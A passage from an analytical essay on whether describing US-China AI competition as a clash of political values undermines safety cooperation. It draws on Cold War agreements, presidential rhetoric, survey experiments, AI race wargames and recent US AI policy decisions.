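The political scientist Matthew Rendall offers another explanation, based more on how people saw the bomb than on how they saw each other. Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean persuading people that something threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary measures. "Macrosecuritisation" means doing this for a threat to all humanity. Rendall builds on the work of Nathan Sears, who asked why great powers agree to treat some dangers this way and not others. A tribute written after Sears's death, *Nathan Sears*, lists nuclear proliferation and biological weapons among the successes of macrosecuritisation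 and international control of atomic energy among its failures.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall asks how a technology that could destroy civilization gets adopted and then becomes almost impossible to remove. Rendall writes in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for an online forum, that in 1945 and 1946, when giving up the bomb would have been easiest, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence. Many scientists and politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their armed forces and alliances around the bomb.

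The second stage lasts much longer because nuclear deterrence appears to work. People widely believe it makes major wars rarer, though any nuclear war would be far more destructive. The chance of disaster in a given year may be low, so each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems.

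On this account, the failure didn't require ideological hostility, because two rivals with no quarrel about values could also have disagreed about the danger until it was too late. A values frame could still make agreement harder by presenting the other regime, rather than the technology, as the main threat to survival. Someone who believes that has a reason to want more of the technology. Rendall thinks the same lock-in might happen with AI if each new advance seems fairly safe but the risks add up.

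### Cooperation that worked

The superpowers cooperated much more successfully when they asked less of each other. The table covers six joint efforts from years when each government still considered the other's system a threat.

| Agreement or program | Shared danger | What each side had to do | How it could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine trials, 1959 | Polio epidemics | Share vaccine and trial results | A visiting scientist examined the trials |
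| Smallpox eradication, 1959–80 | Smallpox arriving from abroad | Supply vaccine, money and staff | Health workers searched for remaining cases |
| Hotline, 1963 | War caused by slow messages | Keep a teletype link working | Operators exchanged test messages |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Radioactive fallout | Stop nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Instruments could detect tests from far away |
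| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions between warships | Signal clearly, keep a safe distance, stop mock attacks | Both crews saw what happened |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | Crews stranded in orbit | Build compatible docking equipment and share designs | Engineers tested it together |

Albert Sabin, an American virologist, had developed an oral polio vaccine from weakened live virus. He needed to test it on a very large population, but millions of American children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. The Soviet Union had serious polio outbreaks and far fewer vaccinated children. Sabin and the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov met in 1956, during the milder period after Stalin's death, on visits approved by both governments, according to the history website Bunk. In 1959 Soviet doctors gave the vaccine to about 10 million children. When the results looked good, the Soviet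 government ordered it for everyone under 20, about 77 million people.

Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, argues that domestic concerns drove both countries' work against disease. Neither government had to put the other's interests first. The World Health Organization (WHO) also gave them a way to cooperate on technical work. In a report quoted in Imperial & Global Forum's *There is no Cold War* (2019), its executive board offered to coordinate the design of field studies and compare results from different countries. Distrust remained, and the WHO addressed it by sending the American virologist Dorothy Horstmann to examine how Soviet doctors had run the trials of Sabin's vaccine and whether their results were reliable. Her favorable report helped the vaccine win acceptance in the United States, as Horstmann recalls in *The Sabin live poliovirus vaccination trials in the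 USSR, 1959* (1991).

The same vaccine is also one of the better examples of politics obstructing cooperation. Its Soviet connections led to a crisis in divided Berlin, according to Clarke (2022). During an outbreak in the summer of 1961, East Germany publicly offered West Germany three million doses of Soviet-made vaccine, and West Germany declined. West Germany hadn't yet approved the live vaccine and had supplies of Salk's, and the offer was partly propaganda from a state it refused to recognize, so this wasn't simply a government refusing an easy safety measure because of who offered it. West Germany began using a live vaccine the following year.

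Cooperation on smallpox began in 1958, when Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's member states to eradicate the disease worldwide. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine over the following two decades, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the WHO's expanded campaign from 1966. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union had already eliminated smallpox at home, but they could stop vaccinating their own people only when nobody could bring it back. Vaccinating people in poor countries therefore protected Americans and Russians too, and it gave neither superpower a military advantage.

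The Incidents at Sea Agreement is more surprising because the people cooperating were naval officers preparing to fight each other. American and Soviet ships had spent years following and harassing one another. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The 1972 agreement set rules for maneuvering and signalling, but didn't limit the number of ships or where they could go. Officers from the two navies met each year to discuss violations in private. In 1983, the year President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", his navy secretary, John Lehman, praised the agreement as an area where relations were improving.

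Governments could help a rival even without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An American president had nothing to gain if a rogue Soviet officer could launch a missile.

Apollo–Soyuz shows that a more symbolic project can be vulnerable to political disputes. In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, using equipment meant to make future rescues possible. To prepare for the flight, Soviet engineers had to tell NASA about the failure that killed the Soyuz 11 crew. The two space agencies then discussed docking a space shuttle with a Soviet station, but that plan faded as relations worsened. In 1982 Reagan let the space cooperation agreement expire in response to martial law in Poland, while the navies kept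 their less prominent agreement. The Soviet political system was the same as when Nixon signed the space agreement in 1972, and it was the conduct of a Soviet ally that provoked Reagan's decision.

### Kennedy in 1963

A closer test of rhetoric follows one president who changed his tone while facing the same rival. In April 1961, a month before he announced the race to the Moon, John F. Kennedy described the communist threat as a "monolithic and ruthless conspiracy". Two years later he sounded quite different. The order of events in 1963 is important:

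- In early April, Soviet negotiators said they were ready to set up a hotline.
- In early June, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to receive American and British negotiators for talks on a nuclear test ban.
- On June 10, Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and said that "no government or social system is so evil" that its people lack virtue.
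- On June 20, the two governments signed the hotline agreement.
- On June 26, Kennedy told a huge crowd in West Berlin that anyone who thought the West could work with the communists should come and see the city.
- On July 2, Khrushchev said he would accept a test ban that left out underground tests.
- On July 25, after ten days of talks, the negotiators finished the treaty.

The American University speech couldn't have caused the decision to hold the test-ban talks, because Kennedy used the speech to announce them. He also announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing. The treaty's main idea, a ban that exempted underground tests, also predated the new tone. The United States and Britain had proposed such a ban in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused.

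Several things had changed since then. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought both leaders close to nuclear war, and one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy in readable form. The hotline was an obvious remedy. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China's leaders, which gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. Leaving out underground tests avoided the old argument about inspectors. The Americans had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev had offered at most three. Summerscales argues more generally that satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling eventually loosened the deadlock over inspections by letting each side watch the other from a distance.

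The speech may still have helped. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. It might have made a deal easier for Khrushchev to defend at home. But he evidently cared more about the terms than the rhetoric, since even this conciliatory speech called communism "profoundly repugnant", and the harsher words in Berlin two weeks later didn't stop the treaty.

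On September 20 Kennedy went further and proposed to the UN that the two countries go to the Moon together. This was a retreat from the contest he had announced to Congress in 1961, although he had privately suggested a joint trip to Khrushchev that June, within two weeks of the announcement. Khrushchev had replied that disarmament should come first. He didn't take up the public offer either, and Kennedy died in November. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with another country without congressional consent. Some members who had agreed to pay for a race saw no reason to pay for a shared expedition. The earlier rhetoric probably did make cooperation harder here, by creating supporters who wanted to win. Military secrecy was also an obstacle, since both countries' space rockets had grown out of their missile programs.

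### Reagan, from 1983 to 1987

On March 8, 1983, Reagan told a convention of evangelical Christians that the Soviet Union was an "evil empire". He framed the rivalry as a contest of values about as strongly as any president has, and he gave the speech partly to turn the audience against a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons. Less than five years later, he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

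The best argument that the language was dangerous comes from the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which officers practiced the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence officers had orders to watch for signs of a surprise attack, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Reagan wrote in his diary that November that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention.

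Reagan's words were only one possible cause of the alarm. The United States was about to put missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and American forces had been exercising close to Soviet borders. The missiles were enough to make Soviet generals feel threatened without the "evil empire" speech, though the speech can't have reassured them. Moscow had also begun its intelligence operation in 1981, almost two years before the speech.

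On January 16, 1984, Reagan gave a much milder speech. He said the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war, and imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple sheltering from the rain together and finding plenty to talk about. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer argues that this was a real change of policy, that Able Archer helped cause it, and that it came more than a year before the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev took power. If she is right, Reagan's rhetoric changed because he had reassessed the danger.

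Others see more continuity in Reagan's policy, and he does seem to have been willing to negotiate even when his language was harshest. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, close to what the INF Treaty eventually did. In January 1983 he signed a directive that listed negotiation among the aims of his Soviet policy, and in February he met the Soviet ambassador privately. Talks on improving the hotline began in August 1983, between the "evil empire" speech and Able Archer, and the two governments agreed in July 1984 to add fax machines.

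The milder speech didn't produce a quick agreement on missiles. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 when the American missiles arrived, and arms talks didn't resume until March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. He wanted to spend less on weapons, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's plans for missile defense in space. He also accepted inspectors, whom Stalin and his successors had kept out. Under the treaty, Americans could watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory day and night, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Utah.

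Reagan kept talking about freedom while he negotiated with the Soviet Union. In June 1987 he stood in West Berlin and challenged Gorbachev to tear down the wall, and that December the two men signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. He took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" only in May 1988, when a reporter in Moscow asked about it and he said he had been talking about another time. His reputation as an anti-communist may even have helped the treaty pass the Senate, 93 to 5, because few Americans could accuse him of being naive about Moscow.

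A frightening crisis and a change in what the other side would accept explain both presidents' agreements better than their speeches do. Two presidents are a very small sample, and neither case shows what would have happened if the president had not softened his language. Still, the timing is evidence against a strong version of the cooperation claim, that leaders must stop describing a contest of values before they can agree on safety.

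### The weapons the Soviet Union promised not to make

The best argument for distrusting the Soviet government is its biological weapons program. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969, but the Soviet Union expanded its own. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official purpose was civilian research. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

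In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that Soviet scientists had also turned smallpox into a weapon. If he is right, the government was preparing to use smallpox while helping the WHO eradicate it.

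Americans who said that a communist dictatorship would cheat were right about this treaty. The closed Soviet system also made cheating easier, because no newspaper or opposition party could ask what so many scientists were doing. Warnings that the other side's political values made its promises unreliable were useful information about risk, even if they also had other purposes.

But the same government signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement about six weeks after the biological weapons convention, and it largely kept to the naval agreement. Violations at sea were easier to detect. Hundreds of people would see a Soviet ship ram an American destroyer, but no outsider would see a scientist growing anthrax in a closed institute. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and the work looked much like vaccine research. Alibek said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. So a government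 that distrusts its rival has good reason to demand proof of compliance, and to be wary of agreements where it can't get any.

Inspections remained difficult after communism ended. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another visit suspected biological sites. They visited civilian sites, but the arrangement had broken down by the mid-1990s, mainly over access to Russia's military laboratories.

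## Does the message change what people choose in surveys and simulations?

The Cold War happened only once, so we can't know what the superpowers would have agreed to if their leaders had spoken differently. Randomized survey experiments can make that kind of comparison on a small scale. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran an early one, reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, as part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

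### Three messages about an arms race

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and other uses. One group of about 500 people read nothing more. Three other groups of about the same size each read one further message:

- Stay ahead of China: some American military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and develop military systems with companies. A leaked official memo compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project and said they put China on a path to "getting there first".
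- Danger of war: both countries might rush to use military AI that they couldn't control, causing catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- Common humanity: this message gave the same warning about accidents, but quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared a disaster for civilization and also thought researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

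People then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

| Message | Agreed with more military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
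|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 46% |
| Danger of war | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

Only the war message had a clear effect. It lowered support for military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's online chapter of the same report, reports that this support fell by 27%. Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and their tables imply that the average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, or by 27% of its starting value. The change was much smaller in percentage points, with the share of people who agreed falling by only three points and the share who disagreed rising from 14% to 20%.

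People who read about staying ahead of China supported both investment and cooperation slightly less than people who read no message, but these differences could easily be due to chance. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any effect much smaller than that of the war message, so it can't rule out that the message about China made people a little less willing to cooperate.

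People's answers to the statements on military investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 (−1 would mean that people who favored one policy always opposed the other). Most people apparently didn't see the two as alternatives. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.12 among people who read the war message, so the message may have made the conflict between the two policies a little more obvious.

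### Why this doesn't test the values frame

The message about staying ahead of China focuses on military power and which country is first in AI, so it combines the security frame with the race narrative. It doesn't mention democracy, freedom or the Communist Party, and its argument doesn't depend on China's political system.

Everyone, including the group that got no further message, had read in the introduction that an arms race with China was beginning, and the statements themselves mentioned China and the race. If the race narrative makes people more willing to take risks, it may already have done so in all four groups. The experiment would then measure only the effect of hearing a bit more of it. The words "surveillance" and "propaganda" could also have made some readers think about China's political system before they saw any message.

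The two statements are also only loosely connected to safety behavior. Neither was about whether a developer should test a system for longer or delay its release. The statement about cooperation combined safety standards with joint research and a loss of American advantages, so someone who wanted the standards might have disagreed with the statement because of the other two parts.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on specific problems. On average, people gave a 48% chance of cooperation on making AI safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance on preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties. The researchers found the lower figure unsurprising because the two governments take different positions on human rights. Americans may therefore expect less cooperation where the political systems clash, but still think cooperation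 on safety has a reasonable chance.

### Newer experiments

Short messages can change people's views on AI policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) gave some of its 2,142 American participants a positive message about AI's effects on the environment, which lowered support for regulating AI. The weak results in 2018 therefore don't mean that people ignore short messages.

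Messages about rivalry can also make people more willing to give up some privacy. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users either of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies and more likely to think that Chinese firms needed data to compete in AI. The researchers think nationalism probably explains the effect, which was strongest among men and people with a college education.

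Critics fear something similar will happen to safety, with people accepting a risk so that their own side can win. But the reminders were about competition and sanctions, not a struggle between political systems. Participants were also giving up their own privacy, which is different from exposing other people to an accident.

*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which messages about a technological threat made people feel less positive toward a foreign AI system. Another of Cheng's experiments attributes an identical model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community to test whether people judge a model by where it comes from. However, someone can dislike a foreign model without wanting their own country to test its models less.

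*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a poster by Zhang and Zu for a 2025 conference, has the design that comes closest to isolating political values. They described a technology, such as an AI chatbot, and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. For foreign technologies, they separately varied whether the owner's country was a friend or a competitor and whether it held free and fair elections. This allows a comparison between democratic and undemocratic competitors.

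The pilot had only 199 American participants, and the full study is planned to recruit 2,200 in each of the United States and China. Participants were somewhat more favorable to technology from democracies, but the difference could have been chance. There was some sign that democracy mattered more for either friends or competitors, but it isn't clear which, because the poster's average ratings are higher for technology from friends while its statistical model shows the opposite. One of them is probably mislabelled. The experiment also measures whether people want to use a foreign product, which is a poor guide to how carefully they would want their own country to develop one.

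No published experiment seems to have isolated the values frame and measured its effect on safety. None seems to have given officials or AI developers different descriptions of the competition and recorded their decisions.

### What voters want

Ordinary polls ask everyone the same question, so they can't show the effect of a message, but they can show whether the public accepts politicians' claim that it must choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China.

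RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance. Pew Research Center asked a similar question about leadership in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The polling firm Change Research also asked about rules, first in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and then in a survey described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

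| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is American leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or higher |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules for safety and fairness even if innovation slows, or fewer rules even if risk rises? | 62% for strict rules, 20% for fewer |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority in favor |
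| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the United States leads in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Pew's poll found much less support for American leadership than RAND's, probably in large part because the two measured it differently. RAND's figure includes mild approval, such as a 6 out of 10. Adding the people who told Pew that leadership was "somewhat" important brings Pew's total to 77%, close to RAND's.

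Majorities can want both leadership and strict rules because a question about leadership leaves out what people would have to give up for it. Someone can think it very important for the United States to lead and still refuse to give up safety tests to achieve it. Many people almost certainly hold both views. If RAND's 72% and Change Research's 62% had come from a single group of voters, at least 34% of them would have wanted both. Some may also think that safer products would help American companies win.

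In Change Research's March 2025 polling, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development of AI, and a majority also preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Swartz concludes that when voters have to choose, most choose safety. Republicans were less enthusiastic about rules than Democrats were, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

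But the wording of a forced choice can make one side more attractive. In a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants slower development, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to being first. TIME reported that the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who wanted to be tough on China could choose caution without feeling they were giving anything up. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative organizations, which has its own reasons to want rules on AI.

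CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, had participants consider arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that a ban could give enemies the upper hand. Afterward, 74% supported the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Many Americans will evidently support an agreement after hearing the main security argument against it. But everyone heard both sides, so we can't tell how many people the warning about enemies persuaded.

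Surveys also find support for AI regulation in China. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the highest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States. People who thought AI was riskier were more supportive, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. The Jamestown Foundation reports that about 80% of Chinese students in another survey thought AI would do more good than harm, and that they also supported government regulation.

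None of the questions about American leadership or rules mentioned a victory for authoritarian values. Some people who would accept a Chinese lead in chatbots might change their minds if told that a dictatorship would then decide how the world uses AI. Voters can also support "strict rules" in a poll without knowing which products the rules would delay.

### Playing out the race

Role-playing games have people make decisions against opponents who react. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies as they develop increasingly powerful AI. Each turn, a team chooses policies and divides its research effort, sometimes in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with the help of dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

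*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included students, staff of AI companies and think tanks, and people at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Most games took place in Britain, the United States or online.

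Political values mattered most near the end of the games, when one side was about to deploy an AI that might dominate the world. The facilitators often saw a state that was behind start a conflict to stop its adversary from locking in its power and values. These attacks ruined games in which the leading side had worked hard on safety. In race models, a follower that hates losing is also willing to gamble, but in these games the gamble was a cyberattack or a war.

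After watching these games, the facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement letting both democratic and non-democratic governments survive. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western countries kept their autonomy, though they saw no easy way to make the winner respect that autonomy.

But a state that fears an adversary's values also fears its power, and the game doesn't separate the two. Companies also neglected safety while competing with one another. No team in the 43 games delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew the risks. This suggests competition can be enough to prevent a delay, whether or not the competitors disagree about politics.

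The facilitators' observations are weak evidence about real governments, for several reasons:

- The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.
- They had written records on the standard form for only 17 of the 43 games, and relied partly on memory for the rest.
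- Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. When they played Chinese leaders, they were guessing how those leaders would behave.
- The rules encouraged a race. The designers gave teams victory conditions and made companies' technology advance quickly unless governments intervened.

Players also know that the game is about to end and that nobody will really die, which makes a last-minute attack much easier to order. Most importantly for the question of values, the facilitators didn't compare games against an ideological rival with games against a purely commercial one, so they couldn't measure how much difference the rival's values made.

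### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would separate three things that are usually mixed together: what the rival is like, how the message describes the competition, and whether the rival is China. It could work like this:

1. Everyone reads the same facts about two countries developing a powerful AI system. The facts include the size of the lead, the chance that the system will escape human control if the leader releases it now, and how much three more months of testing would reduce that chance. Nobody reads about an arms race.
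2. The researcher randomly describes the rival as a democracy or a dictatorship, without naming it. A separate group reads the dictatorship version with China's name added.
3. Each person then randomly gets a message that uses the values frame, the security frame or the dominance frame, or gets no message.
4. Participants decide how long to test the system and whether to warn the rival about a dangerous fault. They also give the highest chance of disaster they would accept to stop the rival from finishing first.

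The last answer would be an estimate of enmity, which researchers have to assume in race models. If the values frame raised enmity or shortened testing more than the other two frames did, its wording would have an effect of its own. If all three frames shortened testing equally, the likely cause would be talk of competition in general. If people tested less when the rival was a dictatorship, even without a message, they would be reacting to the regime itself, and changing the rhetoric would not alter that.

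Researchers should also check what each message made people afraid of. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes useful questions about how likely an AI arms race is to lead to war between the United States and China, and how likely AI is to shift global power in favor of authoritarianism. If a values message increased only the fear of war, it would be working as a security message.

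To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the war message had in 2018, an experiment would need roughly 750 people in each group. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public in the United States, and probably in China, but too few people run frontier laboratories or negotiate treaties for a study of them to be that large.

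Researchers could learn more from a small sample of officials and developers by asking each person to decide several cases. They could also run role-playing games, randomly giving some teams a briefing about democracy and others one about market share. Facilitators shouldn't know which briefing a team has read, and outsiders should judge the results. Even so, with 43 games split between the two briefings, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as attacks in 30% of games with one briefing and more than 70% with the other.

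## Has the message sped up deployment or weakened AI safety rules?

Politicians have made real decisions about AI safety while companies, advisers and colleagues warned them about China. The table covers five American ones.

| Decision | Who brought up China, and in which frame | Outcome | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety bill, SB 1047, September 2024 | Investors and lobbyists; dominance and security | The governor vetoed it | Doubts about which models it covered; fear of losing companies to other states |
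| Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Trump's AI adviser, after the decision; dominance | Trump repealed it | A campaign promise; a mass repeal of Biden's orders |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The White House; dominance and security | Fewer rules, more government testing | The administration's general dislike of regulation |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Members of Congress and companies; dominance and security | The Senate rejected it; Trump then issued an order against state laws | The cost of following many different laws |
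| Order on testing before release, May 2026 | Trump and a former adviser; dominance | Trump postponed it, then signed a weaker version | Dislike of regulation, lobbying, infighting |

The values frame doesn't appear in the second column. Some of these people also talked about democracy, but their main arguments against safety rules didn't depend on whether China held free elections.

### California's safety bill

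SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to plan for catastrophic risks such as a biological attack, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down models they controlled. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

Andreessen Horowitz cited competition with China in its campaign against California's AI regulation bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the firm claimed on its campaign website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for voters to send. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that the bill might drive developers abroad. These are arguments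 about dominance and security. Most of the letter concerned other issues, including legal liability for startups, vague wording and the constitutional limits on what a state can regulate.

Other opponents relied on China less or not at all. The trade groups SIIA and CTA said in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security and push users towards "less safe foreign models", without naming a country. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* was about America's global leadership. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) used Europe as a cautionary example, saying it had regulated its technology industry into failure. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, arguing that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (quoted in Roll Call, 2024).

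The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) doesn't mention China. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Taken literally, these objections support regulating more models, the opposite of what the campaign wanted.

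Newsom may have had reasons he didn't give. Tech Policy Press reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and other federal politicians from California had echoed the industry's warnings about innovation. Newsom boasted in his message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he had an interest in keeping them there. But a governor worried about losing companies has as much reason to worry about Texas as about China. Andreessen Horowitz's letter listed technology companies that had moved their headquarters to Texas and North Carolina or built large sites there.

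Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another AI safety bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), and it protects employees who report dangers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced systems. Warnings about China had grown louder by then, especially after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If those warnings had been the reason for the veto, Newsom should have found SB 53 harder to sign.

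But SB 53 is a much lighter law. It relies mainly on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped a release. The campaign may therefore have helped weaken California's rules without preventing them, but the record doesn't show how much the argument about China contributed compared with the other complaints.

### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later said R1 proved Trump right because Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer.

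R1 can't have caused the repeal, because the Republican Party had promised it in its July 2024 platform. There, the party accused Biden of using the order to impose "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. This was an argument about political values, but it was aimed at American Democrats. Trump also repealed dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, many of them unrelated to technology. Sacks's argument looks like a justification added later, though it may have made the old requirement harder to bring back.

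Some testing continued without the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) notes that leading developers were still voluntarily submitting models to a federal testing center. The repeal removed a legal duty to report results, and it's hard to tell how much companies cut back on testing because of it.

### The AI Action Plan and state laws

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the web page for the July 2025 plan, gives a commercial and strategic reason for the White House wanting to win: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The plan called for removing regulations, building data centers faster and exporting American AI. It also recommended keeping federal money away from states with "burdensome AI regulations", although WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website, notes that the plan made an exception for "prudent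 laws" that didn't unduly restrict innovation.

The plan also recommended that federal agencies test frontier models for national security risks and support research on understanding and controlling AI systems. So in the same document, the administration used the dominance frame to argue for fewer rules and the security frame to argue for more testing.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives had already passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of a budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many of those senators had talked about beating China, but they also worried about protecting children and about taking power away from the states. In this case, the race narrative was not enough on its own to win a vote against safety rules.

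In December 2025, Trump again described a race with adversaries for supremacy, in an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Google had made a security argument in March 2025, when it asked for one national framework "focused on protecting national security". But a company that sells in fifty states would save money by following a single set of rules even without competition from China.

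### The postponed order

In spring 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Mythos, from the public because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The White House responded by drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity that would have let developers give the government up to 90 days of access to their most powerful models before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that participation was voluntary and that the draft explicitly ruled out a licensing system.

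Trump cancelled the signing on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to endanger that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned him that morning. Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, cites reports that Sacks warned the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also worried that a later government might make the voluntary reviews compulsory.

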